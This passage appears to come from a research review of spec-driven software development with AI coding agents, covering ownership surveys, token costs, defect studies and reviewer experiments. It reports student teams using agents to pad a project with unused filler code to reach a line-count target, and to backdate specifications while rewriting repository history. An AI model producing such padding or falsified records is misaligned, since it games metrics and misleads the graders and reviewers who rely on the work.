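The researchers found 27 prompts that asked for a specification, with a median length of 120 words. The shortest was "you can write the spec", and one of 66 words asked for a specification for each part of an application. The specifications that agents committed had a median length of 677 words, so the agents probably supplied most of the wording and many of the decisions. Those specifications also looked better than the unlabelled ones, since 91% had acceptance criteria, compared with 73%. A document can therefore have every recommended section even if no person has thought much about its contents.

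Teams could just as easily link code to a specification without any thought. In one project, every added line of code came from a commit that named an existing specification, but 99.5% of the project's 137,733 lines were filler that an agent had generated to reach the size target and that the application never used. Another team had written no specifications by the last day, so it asked its agent for some that appeared to date from the start of the project. It then rewrote the project's history to include them, although three had dates from before the repository existed.

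Pinto and colleagues also surveyed 33 of the 36 students. Of these, 33% agreed that the specification was truly theirs, and 27% said the same of the code. The typical student claimed credit for half the ideas but a fifth of the code, and had read 30% of the generated code before saving it. Most (55%) could not change the code without the agent, although 52% felt responsible for its defects.

Students who read more of the code tended to feel more ownership of it. The share of specifications written by agents had no clear effect on this feeling, but the researchers could measure that share only per pair, and 18 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

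The assignment encouraged shortcuts because it was due in one week and the grade depended partly on the number of lines. Professional engineers usually have to deal with the consequences of what they build, but a company that requires a specification for every change and checks only that one exists gives them a similar incentive to take shortcuts.

### What specifications cost

One team in Agarwal and colleagues' Reddit records compared spec-driven development with direct prompting. The spec-driven runs typically used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". This was not a controlled study, but other posts also reported no clear gain.

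A simple model shows when the extra tokens could pay for themselves. Suppose direct prompting succeeds with probability $p$, a spec-driven run succeeds with probability $q$ and costs $k$ times as much, and the developer starts again after each failure. The expected costs are proportional to $1/p$ and $k/q$, so the specification saves tokens only when

$$q > k\,p.$$

Since $q$ cannot exceed 1, a method that uses twice as many tokens per attempt saves tokens overall only if direct prompting fails more than half the time. If it uses three times as many, direct prompting must fail more than two thirds of the time. This fits the common habit of writing specifications for large features and skipping them for small tasks. This calculation leaves out people's time and the harm from unnoticed failures, which can easily matter more than tokens.

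Specifications don't clearly save people's time either. Interviewees described shifting effort from coding to planning, hoping to reduce rework later. Some tool makers found a short specification easier to review than code, but several users found long agent-written ones tiring. In Scott Logic's *Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025), a developer who used Spec Kit to rebuild a feature of a hobby app complained of "a sea of markdown documents, long agent run-times and unexpected friction".

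### Whether the software is better

Consultancies claim large benefits from specifications, but independent evidence of these benefits is much weaker. EY, for example, says in *Will AI Specification-Driven Development Redefine Software Design?* that specifications cut delivery times by up to 50% and defects by 40%.

Most of the people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed thought that agents worked more reliably with a specification. According to Thoughtworks (2026), teams using OpenSpec also report more predictable output and fewer unintended changes. But models were improving at the same time, and the interviewees could not separate the effect of specifications from that of better models.

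Hill's *Does spec-driven development reduce defects?* (2026) examines the industry's claims using 88,052 pull requests from 119 open-source repositories. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Hill identifies spec-driven work by signs such as a linked issue, a reference to a design document, or structured requirements in the pull request's description. A pull request linked to a two-line bug report could therefore count as spec-driven. This is a much looser practice than writing a specification for an agent to implement.

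*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) instead scored the quality of specifications in 114 repositories from 0 to 30, using criteria such as clarity, completeness and consistency, and compared the scores with project outcomes. The table gives medians for each group.

| | Lowest scores | Middle | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes, as a share of commits | 20.4% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
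| Likely bugs per 1,000 lines | 0.248 | 0.278 | 0.235 |
| Likely vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 0.178 | 0.274 | 0.092 |
| Contributors | 3 | 5.5 | 12.5 |

Projects with the best specifications spent a smaller share of their commits on bug fixes. But an automated scanner found about as many likely bugs in their code as in the code of projects with the worst specifications. Likely vulnerabilities were more common in the middle group than in the worst, which makes it less plausible that better specifications simply lead to fewer faults. The best-specified projects also had four times as many contributors as the worst, and a larger team might produce both better specifications and fewer faults. Claudino and colleagues therefore treat these results as hypotheses to test, not as proof of a benefit.

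InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (2026) describes a very small controlled comparison. Five experienced reviewers each examined two AI-written versions of a small banking service, one with its specification and one with only a list of its functions.

| | With the specification | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Departures from the specification found | 52.5% | 51.8% |
| Findings tied to a particular requirement | 81% | 0% |
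| Average time | 48 minutes | 27 minutes |

Reviewers took much longer with the specification and did not find more faults. Language models acting as reviewers showed the same pattern in 90 further reviews. Reviewers without the specification often couldn't tell whether the program's behaviour was intended. The zero in the table reflects this difficulty, but it was also inevitable, because those reviewers had no requirements to cite. The experiment had only five reviewers, so it could have missed a moderate improvement in finding faults.

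The same author also tested whether specifications help models write code. On ten kinds of small function, two strong models had a pass rate of 59% when they wrote the code directly, 92% when they wrote a specification first, and 95% when they instead reasoned about edge cases first. On these tasks, most of the benefit apparently came from the extra reasoning.

The harder banking service gave a different result. A weak model passed 23.8% of the checks when asked for code alone, and did no better when asked for a specification and code in one reply. It reached 45% when it wrote the specification first and implemented it in a fresh step. The gain could be chance, since the comparison had only four runs, and some of it may have come from running the model twice. A strong model, which already did very well, gained only about two percentage points from a specification.

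### Whether the benefit comes from thinking first

Agarwal and colleagues similarly suggest that the reported improvements in software may come mainly from developers working out what they want before delegating, rather than from the agent having a document to follow. One interviewee said that writing a specification "clarifies the objective even to yourself". If so, anything that makes people plan first should help about as much, including the planning modes in ordinary coding agents.

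To test the idea, Agarwal and colleagues propose giving developers the same tasks under three conditions. In one, the developer writes a specification and gives it to the agent. In another, they write it but the agent never receives it. In the last, they write none. If $G$, $W$ and $N$ are the average results under these conditions, in that order, the total benefit of a specification divides into two parts:

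$$G - N = (W - N) + (G - W).$$

The benefit of a specification has two parts, the effect of having thought about the task and the effect of giving the agent the document. Suppose clients accept 70% of the programs when the agent has the specification, 65% when the developer writes one but withholds it from the agent, and 50% when there is none. Thinking first would account for 15 of the 20 percentage points gained, and giving the agent the document for the other 5. Agarwal and colleagues want to repeat the test with different models, because the document may help a stronger model less.

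The choice of tasks would matter a great deal, because a typical benchmark problem leaves the developer little to work out. A better task would be a vague request from a client who can answer questions. The client would have to judge the results by what they wanted, because judging them by the specification would favour the agent that had received it.

The three conditions leave out the most common practice, in which an agent drafts the specification and a person reads some of it. Reading a draft can also make people think; one tool maker asks "is that what I want?" while reading. A person who types "LGTM" without reading would get none of this benefit, however good the document is. Researchers could measure the difference by adding two groups, one that has to correct an agent's draft and one that never sees it.

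Even this larger experiment would miss part of a specification's value if it ended when the first version was finished, because engineers may not need the reasons recorded in the specification until years later.
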